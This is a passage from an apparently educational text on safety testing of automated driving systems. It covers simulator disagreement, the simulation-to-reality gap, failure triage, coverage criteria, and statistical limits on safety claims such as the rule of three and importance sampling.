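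A pedestrian who crosses against a red light is at fault, but a car with a clear view and enough room should still stop. For a requirement such as "never hit a pedestrian", it is therefore better to filter reported violations by whether the car could have avoided the collision than by who was at fault. Fault is a more useful filter for collisions between vehicles, where each driver has to rely on the others to follow some rules.

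Testers disagree about whether to include behaviour that is physically possible but very unlikely. One argument for including it is that large fleets do meet rare events. A fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year will meet an event that occurs once in 10 million kilometres about ten times a year. Unlikely behaviour can also expose a weakness that matters in more common situations. For example, random steering left the vehicle in front blocking TransFuser's lane, but a breakdown can block the lane too.

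The objection to a search with this much freedom is that it produces more failures than engineers can examine, most of which will never occur on a road. Fixing them can also make the car worse, since a car that is ready for every oncoming driver to swerve will drive very slowly on any two-way street. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo starts from its earlier tests, the system's intended conditions, and data on human crashes and near-crashes, then adds new conflicts from road tests and simulations. This keeps the scenarios realistic. The added conflicts matter because records of human driving can't show how other people will act around a car that doesn't behave like a human driver.

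Both sides have a point, and a team can combine the two approaches by letting the search include unlikely behaviour, then looking for the most ordinary scenario that produces the same failure. The repair is urgent if a parked car triggers the failure as reliably as a swerving one, but it can wait if only a sequence of five strange manoeuvres does.

### The same test in another simulator

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a pedestrian-warning system, PeVi, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was a straight street with one pedestrian crossing from the right. An evolutionary search varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. A run was critical if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian, and a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

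The search found critical scenarios in both simulators. But when Borg and colleagues ran the same scenarios in each, the safety violations differed notably, as did the movements of the car and the pedestrian. They also looked for the conditions under which PeVi fails. It was likely to fail in both simulators when the car drove faster than 72 km/h, but no other condition they found held in both. A developer with only one simulator might have spent weeks investigating those other conditions.

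Part of the difference can come from the connection between the programs. Pro-SiVIC sent data every 40 milliseconds, but the program running PeVi lost about a fifth of the messages. The researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They found that this removed the effect.

In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola and colleagues test a lane-keeping network on generated roads in two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings, and give priority to failures that occur in both. The pair predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular vehicle (here a small-scale one), better than either simulator alone. This was still a comparison between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also combines several simulators.

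Agreement between two simulators is stronger evidence of a real failure when they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each raises a false alarm on 20% of safe roads. If their errors are independent, both will raise one on only 4% of safe roads, but if both overestimate the tyres' grip in the same way, they may both do so on nearly 20%. Requiring agreement also discards some real failures. If each simulator independently reveals 80% of them, both will reveal only 64%, while at least one will reveal 96%. It is therefore reasonable to use agreement to decide which failures to examine first, but not to discard those that only one simulator reports.

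### The simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how the system behaves in the simulator and in the physical world. It can cause false confidence, when the system passes in simulation but would fail on the road, and false alarms, when the system fails only in simulation. Checking reported violations can uncover only the false alarms, because a failure that doesn't occur in simulation is never reported.

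An earlier study by Stocco and colleagues, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), compared tests on a small physical car with tests on its digital twin. Important differences remained even though the twin was faithful. But for some test configurations, the simulated outcome carried over to the physical car, or the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the car would do. Engineers could skip the physical test in those cases.

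General figures for how often failures carry over are hard to find. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only eight reported how often the system passed or failed, or a human had to take over. They want researchers to run matched tests and publish all four combinations of results. This invented example of 100 scenarios shows why.

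| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 80 | 5 |
| Fails in the simulator | 9 | 6 |

The verdicts agree in 86% of the scenarios, but the simulator missed five of the 11 real failures, and nine of the 15 failures it reported were false alarms.

Most work on the gap between simulation and reality tries to narrow it. Of the 179 studies in the review that tried to do this, 56 combined real equipment with simulation. For example, a physical car might drive on an empty track while a computer adds virtual traffic to its sensor data, so the tyres and brakes are real but a collision with a virtual car does no harm. Another 41 used generative models, chiefly to make simulated images look more real, and others improved the models of sensors or of other road users. More realistic images do not necessarily make test verdicts more accurate, because they may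 not change how the car behaves. A small timing error, however, can determine whether the car stops before hitting a pedestrian.

Engineers can also correct for the gap statistically. Sim2Val, which Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, combines a few matched tests with many simulations by means of control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real average is

R + β (S_all − S_matched),

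where R is the real average in the matched tests, S_matched is the simulated average in the same tests, S_all is the average over all simulations, and β is a weight. Suppose the smallest gap to a pedestrian averages 2.0 metres on the track and 2.4 metres in the matching simulations, and 2.9 metres over thousands of simulations. With β = 1, the estimate is 2.5 metres. This works only if real and simulated results rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, β should be close to zero and the simulations add nothing.

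### Validating a simulator for a stated use

No simulator is valid for everything. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend stating which decision the simulation is to support, under which conditions, and how much error is acceptable. For a test of emergency braking on dry roads at up to 50 km/h, validation could go like this:

1. List what decides the outcome, such as the distance at which the car detects the pedestrian, the delay before it brakes and its deceleration.
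2. Set a tolerance for each quantity before taking any measurements.
3. Run a range of scenarios on a test track and in the simulator, several times each, and include some in which the car only just stops.
4. Compare the quantities and the verdicts, and record the conditions that the comparison covered.

The track data must be new. If engineers have already used the measurements to adjust the simulated brakes, a good match with them is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

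Suppose the physical car stops up to one metre later than the simulated one. If the simulated car stops three metres short of the pedestrian, the physical car should also stop in time, but if it stops only 40 centimetres short, the physical car could hit the pedestrian. Testers can require a gap of at least a metre in the simulator, but this causes more false alarms. Repeating the simulation won't help, because every repeat has the same braking error. The result also doesn't extend to rain, or to a detector that the developers have retrained since.

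### Grouping and tracing failures

Among the failures that remain, many will have the same cause, like TransFuser's repeated collisions with a stopped vehicle.

A program can group failures by describing each with a few numbers, such as the two vehicles' speeds, the angle of impact and the time between detection and braking, and then clustering them. If weather settings dominate the description, the program will separate two identical crashes because one happened in rain and the other in sunshine. It may also group two failures that look alike but have different causes, for example if the network failed to detect the pedestrian in one and the brakes responded late in the other. Engineers should therefore examine several failures from each group before treating the group as a single fault.

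Simplifying the scenario helps find the cause. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of a failing test, such as a second car or the fog, and keeps each removal if the failure still occurs. If the simulation is flaky, one passing run doesn't show that the removed part mattered, so each step needs several runs.

In a system with separate components, engineers can then replace the components' outputs one at a time. They first give the planner the true positions of all objects instead of the perception network's output. If the car stops in time, perception is the likely cause. If it still crashes, they look at the planned path. A path that leads into the pedestrian suggests a planning fault, while a safe path that the car didn't follow suggests a control fault. Sometimes more than one change could have prevented the crash, such as better detection or a planner that slows down when the detector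 is unsure, and the developers have to decide which component to improve.

For an end-to-end network, where replacing outputs doesn't work, engineers can change the scene, for instance by clearing the fog or giving the pedestrian brighter clothes, and see which changes stop the failure. Borg and colleagues also warn that the fault may lie outside the system, in the simulator or in another supplier's sensor model.

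Some of this work is becoming automatic. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites ROCAS, which analyses the root causes of accidents, and FixDrive, which automatically repairs driving behaviour for $0.08 per violation, according to the FixDrive paper's title.

### Retesting after a repair

A scenario needs as many runs after a repair as it had before. If it failed in four of ten runs before the repair and in none of ten afterwards, a difference at least that favourable would occur about 4% of the time even if the repair had no effect. With two failures before and none after, the figure is 24%, so the repair may not have worked.

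A pass can also mean that the new version drives differently and no longer meets the dangerous situation. To prevent this, the tester should have the pedestrian start moving when the car is a set distance away rather than at a fixed time. Trying other speeds and distances can also show whether the developers fixed only the scenario they were given.

A repair can break another requirement. For example, a change to SMIRK that reduces missed pedestrians could cause more ghost braking. Retraining a network is even riskier because it can change the output for any image, including those the old version handled well. Developers therefore have to rerun all earlier tests and check every requirement.

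Running 200 stored scenarios ten times each, at five minutes per run, would take 167 hours. Running each one once takes 17 hours, and the developers can then repeat only those whose verdict has changed. If ten of the 200 scenarios fail in half of their runs, about five will differ from the previous results by chance, even if the software is unchanged, so the developers also need to repeat the scenarios with changed verdicts on the old version.

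## Measuring how much has been covered

Rerunning stored scenarios after a repair shows whether known failures have come back. It does not test new situations, so the team still has to decide which scenarios to add and when to stop. In ordinary software, testers use a coverage criterion to help make these decisions. This is a rule that divides what needs testing into items and counts how many the tests have reached.

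### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Suppose a program for a car park has separate branches of code for cars, lorries and lost tickets. If the tests involve only cars and lorries, they cover two of the three branches, and the tester knows to try a lost ticket next. Once the tests cover every branch, the team has a reason to stop or to move on to a stricter criterion. An uncovered branch is a definite gap in the tests, but full coverage doesn't prove the program correct, because the lorry branch might still charge the wrong price on Sundays.

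Code coverage works for conventional programs because engineers build them from well-defined parts that they can analyse, as *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) points out. A neural network has few branches and typically performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph of an empty road can execute every line of its code. Whether the network recognises a pedestrian depends on the numbers that pass through that code. Code coverage is still useful for a conventional planner or controller connected to the network.

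Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 900 out of 1,000 neurons do so, coverage is 90%. But the other 100 neurons don't correspond to recognizable situations, so the tester doesn't know what scenario to write next. A neuron also counts as covered if it responds to a pedestrian at noon, even if the network overlooks the same pedestrian at dusk. Failures depend on the combined behavior of many neurons, so there is little reason to expect coverage to correlate strongly with the failures that tests reveal.

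Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, add that such measures require access to the network's internals, which outside suppliers often refuse. Any measure of the system's internals can also overlook circumstances that its designers never considered. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, give the example of a courier robot that detects two people but not the sheet of glass between them, and tries to drive through the gap. Tests could exercise every component of the robot without including any glass.

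Neelofar and Aleti propose the TISA metrics, which measure tests without examining the internals of the system being tested. Each test is placed in a two-dimensional space, where testers can see how varied the tests are and which areas are still empty. Neelofar and Aleti report a strong correlation between these metrics and the number of bugs found in simulations of complete vehicles.

A correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found can come from suite size alone. A suite of 500 tests will usually cover more than a suite of 50 and also find more bugs, even if the choice of tests makes no difference. Testers should therefore compare suites of the same size.

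### Combinations of conditions

Combinations of driving conditions are the obvious items to count when testing a complete vehicle, but there are far too many to test them all. Ul Haq and colleagues' domain model, for example, has 32 attributes and billions of possible combinations.

Combinatorial testing sets a smaller target. In its most common form, called pairwise or 2-way coverage, every pair of values must occur together in at least one test. With three attributes that have two values each, there are eight combinations, but four scenarios cover all the pairs:

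| Scenario | Weather | Road | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sun | straight | day |
| 2 | sun | curved | night |
| 3 | rain | straight | night |
| 4 | rain | curved | day |

The four tests cover every pair of conditions. Rain, for example, occurs with both kinds of road and both kinds of light. But a car that fails only on a curved road in rain at night would pass all four tests.

The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes, because one scenario with 32 attributes contains 496 pairs of values. If each attribute had only two values and there were no constraints, eight scenarios would cover every pair. Ul Haq and colleagues needed 90, which they generated with the tool PICT. Some of these scenarios took 20 minutes to simulate. If all 90 took that long, the total would be 30 hours.

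Ninety scenarios also contain many combinations of three values by chance. Three attributes with five values each have 125 such combinations, and each combination has about a 50% chance of appearing in 90 randomly filled scenarios. A tester therefore can't rely on finding a failure that needs three conditions at once. Even if the combination occurs, another attribute may hide the failure, such as a speed low enough for the car to recover. The attributes also leave out timing. A pedestrian who steps out just as the car emerges from a tunnel belongs to the same combination as one who steps out ten seconds later.

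Testers can require 3-way coverage for the attributes that matter most. Ul Haq and colleagues used a machine-learning method to rank the attributes by how well they predicted whether offline and online tests would agree. They kept six attributes for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda. They then added scenarios to cover every combination of three attribute values for Autumn and Chauffeur, and of the two attributes' values for Komanda. The ranking came from the 90 pairwise scenarios, so it could easily have missed an attribute that matters only in combination with two others.

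Ul Haq and colleagues used pairwise coverage to gather varied data and didn't compare it with random scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show that pairwise coverage finds more failures. The three networks failed so often that almost any 90 scenarios would have revealed many failures.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines 2-way or 3-way coverage with boundary coverage. For each continuous quantity, such as speed or road friction, the tests must include both ends of each range and any point where safety-relevant behaviour changes abruptly. It then looks for the smallest set of scenarios that meets all these conditions. For the SMIRK braking system, boundary tests would include a pedestrian moving at just under 15 km/h, the limit of the system's intended conditions, and times to collision just above and below four seconds, where the camera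 check begins. Boundary tests are sensible and take little effort, but a neural network can also fail in the middle of a range, where nothing in the specification changes.

### Scenarios and situations

Scenario coverage measures how many scenarios on a list of known ones the vehicle has encountered, in simulation or on the road. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that testers can describe scenarios in more or less detail, and that many situations can occur within one scenario. One daylight overtaking manoeuvre with a 20-metre gap would mark "overtake a slower car" as covered, although a 10-metre gap in the rain might cause a crash. The list also includes only scenarios that somebody thought of or recorded.

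Situation coverage is more detailed. The *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which runs in CARLA, defines a situation as the simulation's initial configuration. The framework records how often it has generated each situation and chooses the next batch to include those that have not yet occurred. Once every situation has occurred, it balances how often each is repeated.

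Measuring coverage by starting situation gives the tester clear guidance on what to run next, but it ignores everything that happens after the start. Two runs with the same start count as the same situation, even if the car brakes early and never comes near the pedestrian in one and reaches the crossing at full speed in the other. Proma and Alexander consider situation coverage promising but say that it needs more empirical research.

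*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) gives a reason for caution. Franco-Vivo simulated a car on a straight, 99-metre road with one to five pedestrians and compared six ways of controlling the pedestrians. A test was "interesting" if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. He ran every method 500 times for each number of pedestrians. The table shows the percentage of interesting tests for four of the methods.

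| Pedestrians' behaviour | One pedestrian | Five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Cross when the car comes close | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Choose actions learned by reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| Plan ahead to approach the car without moving erratically | 14.1% | 37.0% |

The random pedestrians had very high coverage of situations and by far the highest coverage of actions, but they produced the fewest interesting tests. They moved in many different ways, but mostly where the car would never meet them. With one pedestrian, random movement produced 19 interesting tests out of 500, compared with 80 for reinforcement learning.

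Part of the difference in coverage arose because the simulation stopped as soon as a test became interesting, which gave the more effective pedestrians less time to collect new situations. The experiment shows that a tester who maximises coverage can end up with many uneventful runs. It doesn't measure the link between coverage and failures, because Franco-Vivo was studying the pedestrians and didn't record whether the car passed or failed.

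### The operational design domain

Coverage of the operational design domain measures how much of the system's intended conditions the tests have reached. Testers divide each condition into ranges, often called bins. Four kinds of weather, five types of road and four speed ranges give 80 combinations. Five well-chosen scenarios can include every individual value, so a report of "100% coverage" may mean that the tests reached only five of the 80 combinations.

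For continuous conditions, the percentage also depends on how the tester divides the range into bins. Suppose a pedestrian can step out anywhere between 0 and 100 metres ahead of the car, and ten tests use distances of 5, 15, 25 metres and so on up to 95. These tests cover every bin if the bins are 10 metres wide, but only a tenth of them if the bins are 1 metre wide. If the car fails only between 31 and 33 metres, a tester using 10-metre bins would report full coverage and no failures.

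*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu et al., 2023) presents GUARD, a framework that works with a continuous range of scenarios instead of fixed bins. GUARD estimates probabilities across that range with Gaussian processes, the same kind of model as the Kriging in SAMOTA, and then divides the range using a probability threshold. Roughly, the tester can treat a region as covered when the model predicts the result there with enough confidence, and run more tests elsewhere. In the paper's evaluation, GUARD did significantly better than existing methods, on measures that include some the paper introduces.

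GUARD's estimates are useful only if similar scenarios tend to have similar results. A smooth model fitted to passes at 25 and 35 metres will probably predict a pass at 32 metres. If the system actually fails at 32 metres, the model may still give a pass a high probability, and the tester will have no reason to run that scenario.

Like fixed bins, GUARD covers only the conditions the tester has included. SMIRK's intended conditions specify the pedestrian's speed but not clothing, so tests could cover those conditions completely even if every test used the same figure in a bright jacket.

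### What surrounds the vehicle during a run

Other criteria measure coverage by what the vehicle encounters during a run instead of the conditions the tester chose beforehand. They can therefore distinguish two runs that start identically but develop differently.

*PhysCov*, a measure of physical coverage (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023), combines the vehicle's sensor readings with the area it could physically reach from its current state. Objects outside that area matter less to its immediate behaviour. If the calculation covers the next second, a car at 36 km/h travels about 10 metres, so a wall 60 metres away makes no difference. Two moments that differ only in that wall count as one item of coverage, whereas a lorry 8 metres ahead creates a new one.

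Hildebrandt and colleagues tested this on two vehicles in two simulators and found a high positive correlation between PhysCov and the number of crashes found. This result and the one for TISA are the most direct evidence that higher coverage goes with more failures, though the same caution about the size of the test suites applies. A measure of surrounding space is likely to miss recognition failures, because a pedestrian in black and one in yellow take up the same space.

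*S3C* (2024) uses scene graphs, which represent the objects around the vehicle as points and the relationships between them, such as "the cyclist is to the right of the car", as links. Each distinct graph can serve as an item to cover. According to the paper, earlier measures often fail to separate inputs that lead to different behaviour, and they give results that driving experts find hard to interpret. A missing graph is easy to interpret because it describes the scene the tester should build next. However, the relationships are coarse. If "near" means anything within 10 metres, a cyclist at 2 metres and one at 9 metres produce the same graph.

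Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, used graphs to compare simulated traffic with real traffic. They drew 18 typical patterns by hand, such as one vehicle following another with a third in the next lane. A program then searched for these patterns within the graphs of 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset of real traffic in six American cities, and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator.

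| Pattern | Real scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead moves out of the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

Only about six of the CARLA scenes contained a vehicle moving out of the lane at a junction. That manoeuvre can suddenly reveal a slower vehicle ahead, so a team using these scenes as tests would have good reason to add more scenes with it. There were also gaps within patterns that CARLA did produce. For example, in the pattern with a vehicle in the next lane, that vehicle rarely drove at 12 to 15 metres per second in CARLA but often did in the real data.

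The 18 patterns reached an overall node coverage of 62%. The nodes are the vehicles and other road users, so this appears to mean that about 38% of them were not part of any listed pattern. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network to compare scenes without a fixed list. It turns each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers, and testers can use these numbers to find near-duplicates and unusual scenes. Both methods mainly examine single moments, so they can miss differences in timing. Mühlenstädt and Bause didn't test a driving system, so their results don't show whether filling the gaps in coverage would reveal more failures.

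### Labelling recorded drives

Measuring the coverage of real drives first requires identifying what happened in each one. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated this in *SCOUT* for 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated vehicles. They used 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, from a large American study of human driving.

A mostly automated, expert-designed process first labelled 10,000 scenes. A vision-language model was trained on 8,000 of these and then labelled the other 80,000 scenes. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce those labels from features that the vehicle's perception software already computes.

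On the 2,000 scenes set aside, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the vision-language model. The F1 score combines the share of reported conflicts that are correct with the share of actual conflicts that a model finds, and 1 is perfect. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the vision-language model. For all 90,000 scenes, that is about eight days of computing instead of 72.

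These scores measure how accurate the labels are, not whether better coverage finds more failures. Coverage is also unusually sensitive to false positives, because a single one is enough to mark a type of conflict as covered even if it never occurred. If the model wrongly reports a rare conflict in 0.1% of 90,000 scenes, the tester will see about 90 false examples of it. Someone should therefore watch a few of the scenes behind every rare label.

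SCOUT may also miss the same things as the system it monitors. If the perception software overlooks a cyclist, its features may contain no trace of the cyclist, and SCOUT will then probably miss the conflict. Such scenes are among the most important for a safety tester to find.

### Requested, realised and valid coverage

A learned simulator may generate an ordinary drive in daylight when a tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night. WM-Cov, the method that Cui and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore separately counts the conditions the tester requested, those the simulator produced, and those with valid evidence. Evidence is valid if the events are plausible and are neither duplicates nor simulator errors. If a tester requests 20 conditions and the simulator produces 16, of which 12 have valid evidence, valid coverage is 12/20, or 60%.

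The difference between requested and realised coverage can depend on the length of the run. In the DriveArena experiment described earlier, 97% of the five-second drives were complete, but only 72% of the 7.5-second drives were. The UniAD planner never responded in one group of 15 longer drives, but a tester who counted requests would have counted all 15 as tests of UniAD.

Cui and colleagues also examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a simulator that generates hazardous traffic. They labelled 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as valid critical situations and 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop where two pieces of the map didn't connect. They then compared several ways of choosing 100 events to keep as evidence.

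| Method of choosing | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Selecting failures for coverage alone was hardly better than selecting at random, and more than half of those selected were artefacts. A strange simulator error often looks like a new kind of event, so it raises a plain coverage count. Selecting by risk avoided artefacts here, but the selected failures covered a much narrower range.

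WM-Cov avoided every artefact, but its selection formula penalises them, so this result shows only that the penalty works once somebody has identified the artefacts. The experiment also tests how to select evidence from events that existed before the comparison began, not how to find new failures.

The labels themselves need care. When Cui and colleagues checked a sample of 141 events, they agreed completely on which were artefacts, but the labels overall matched in only 41% of cases. Most disagreements concerned duplicates. That matters for the stopping rule, which depends on recognising when a failure is new. Under this rule, testers may stop when all of these conditions hold:

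- recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure;
- the estimated failure rate has a narrow enough range of uncertainty;
- the share of artefacts is low;
- no required condition is still missing.

On a second collection, which Cui and colleagues built to resemble a world model's output, testing with WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs and admitted no artefacts. Choosing by coverage alone took 109 runs and admitted some artefacts, but reached higher coverage.

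A lack of new results can also mean that the search is stuck. In the SimFusion experiments, for example, the surrogate-assisted search kept returning to one dangerous region. Before stopping, it makes sense to run a different search or a batch of random scenarios to see whether either finds something new.

### The case against coverage criteria

Sifakis argues that nobody can define coverage criteria that are both simple and relevant for automated vehicles. Tests would have to cover the many possible road layouts and the many ways traffic can move on each one. Manufacturers often cite the number of simulated miles, but a million miles on an empty motorway would include no junctions. Sifakis says this number has no technical value unless manufacturers can explain how simulated miles correspond to real ones.

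Sifakis's most serious objection is that passing a hard test doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. He cites simulation experiments in which automated drivers coped with a difficult situation and then failed in an easier version, with fewer vehicles or more space between them. Testers often try the hardest scenarios and assume that a car that passes will also handle easier ones, which would be reasonable only if the car behaved rationally. If it can fail in easier scenarios, a pass in one part of a bin is weak evidence about the rest of the bin, and no way of drawing the bins completely solves the problem.

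An incomplete measure can still expose a gap. The 18 traffic patterns leave out much of what happens on roads, but they were enough to show that CARLA's traffic almost never included a common manoeuvre at junctions. Sifakis himself wants testers to choose scenarios using statistics from real traffic, and a comparison with Argoverse is a small step towards that.

His argument is convincing against using coverage as proof of safety or as the only reason to stop testing, but weaker against using it to choose the next test. If a car is meant to drive in fog and no test contains fog, the team should add some, whether or not anyone can define complete coverage. Finding low coverage of something that matters helps the team choose tests, even though high coverage would mean only that no more gaps can be found with that particular measure.

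A team can therefore use several measures that have different weaknesses. Pairwise coverage of the intended conditions takes little computation and quickly reveals missing combinations. A physical or graph-based measure then shows whether the runs developed differently. A comparison with real traffic can reveal patterns that the simulator rarely produces. Reporting these results separately is better than averaging them into one percentage, which would hide the gaps.

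### Requirements that no test has violated

Requirement coverage is easy to satisfy, even though it seems the measure closest to safety. If the oracle checks all six TransFuser requirements in every run, a single run covers 100% of them. The search methods instead count violated requirements, but this measures the success of the search, so a perfectly safe car would score zero no matter how well the team had tested it.

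If no test has violated a requirement, the system may therefore meet it, the chosen scenarios may make a violation impossible, or the tests may not have found a violation yet. In the original TransFuser experiment, neither random search nor MORLOT made the car hit a static object. TransFuser may be good at avoiding signs and traffic lights, or perhaps the search couldn't push the car far enough off course, because it could change only the weather, the light, the vehicle in front and the pedestrian. A longer search might also have caused a collision.

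Testers can first check whether the requirement ever applied. A rule such as "whenever the light is red, stop before the line" holds automatically in a run where every light is green. In signal temporal logic, such a run can even have a high robustness value. If the car approached a red light in only six of 48 runs, only those six are evidence for the requirement. A run can also be too short for a violation to occur, as in the two steering tests that the car passed only because the road ended before it could drift far enough.

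To find out whether a violation is possible, the team can put a deliberately bad driver into the same scenarios, for example one that ignores red lights or steers towards the kerb. If the oracle records no violation even with this driver, either the scenarios can't test the requirement or the oracle is broken. A recorded violation shows that the simulator can produce the failure and the oracle can detect it, but it doesn't show that the search can provoke the same failure in the real system.

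The degree of violation helps the team judge whether a longer search is worthwhile. If the smallest distance to a static object falls from 80 to 20 centimetres over the session, the search is making progress and should continue. If it stays at 80 centimetres, the team should try other scenarios or a better score before drawing a conclusion.

None of these checks can prove that the system always meets the requirement. A car that runs one red light in ten would still have a 53% chance of stopping at all six lights.

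## What test results can support in a safety claim

A car that stops correctly at six out of six red lights could still run as many as 39% of them in the long run, because a car with that failure rate has a 5% chance of stopping at all six. A safety claim needs a far lower limit, which the searches described so far can't provide.

A search can prove that failures exist, but it can't measure how often they occur, because it selects dangerous scenarios. In the replication by Giamattei and colleagues, even random search recorded about six violations per four-hour session on the straight road. This doesn't mean that TransFuser would break a requirement on one real drive in eight, because random search draws from the ranges the tester allowed. A representative sample would include each situation as often as it occurs where the car is meant to drive.

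A search result can give a lower limit on the crash rate if someone knows how common the scenario is. If one drive in 50,000 contains a certain kind of cut-in and the car always crashes in it, then the car crashes on at least one drive in 50,000. The result gives no upper limit, because the car may also crash in scenarios the search didn't find.

### The bound for failure-free testing

Like repeats of a single scenario, n independent runs drawn from representative traffic all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure per run. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

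(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Failure-free runs | 95% upper limit | Time at five minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6% | 4 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
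| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs therefore takes 2,500 hours of testing, or about 104 days on one machine. A hundred machines could finish in just over a day, so computing is not the main obstacle for a well-funded team. If one run fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

Meeting the two conditions is harder. Ten repeats each of 3,000 scenarios don't count as 30,000 independent runs, and if the car is to drive in a whole country, 30,000 runs through one simulated town don't represent the conditions it will face.

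If developers fix the failures that a sample revealed and then rerun the same sample, a clean result shows mainly that they fixed those failures. They need a fresh sample, but they can't keep drawing fresh samples until one comes out clean. A system with a failure rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of passing each sample of n tests, so after 14 samples it is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

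### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to road tests. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet's death rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to do this. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires observing nearly a hundred deaths.

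Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week, according to US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) figures in School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing*. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes a little over two and a half years.

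But those miles come from many versions of the software. A version that stays in service for ten weeks would drive 20 million miles. If there were no deaths in that time, the upper limit would be 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. To count all the miles, the company has to argue that each new version is at least as safe as the ones before it.

Less severe events take fewer miles to test because they are more common. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once per million miles, a fleet needs only 3 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. Waymo's published comparisons mostly cover these less severe events. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites company figures of 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school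 bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer claims 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

These are the company's own claims, and they depend on which crash figures it chose for human drivers, since people don't report every minor crash and they drive on a different mix of roads. Still, a difference of that size would be hard to explain by the choice of benchmark alone. The figures count only crashes, so they leave out traffic violations that don't cause one.

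### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester run dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic, q(x) the probability with which the test program draws it, and F(x) equal 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate from n runs is

(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

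The ratio p/q is the weight of a run. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one drive in 1,000, and the test program makes this happen in half of all runs. Each run in which a pedestrian steps out then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, all of them after a pedestrian stepped out, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one collision in 10,000 drives. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce 50 collisions.

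The tester chooses q and so knows it exactly, but p has to come from a model of real traffic, usually one fitted to recordings of how people drive and walk. If pedestrians actually step out on one drive in 500, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. Further runs narrow the range of uncertainty around the wrong number without correcting it, which makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. The model can also get the frequency of each condition right but miss how the conditions are correlated. If people hurry more in the rain and the model treats hurry and rain as independent, it will give too little weight to a pedestrian who runs across a wet road.

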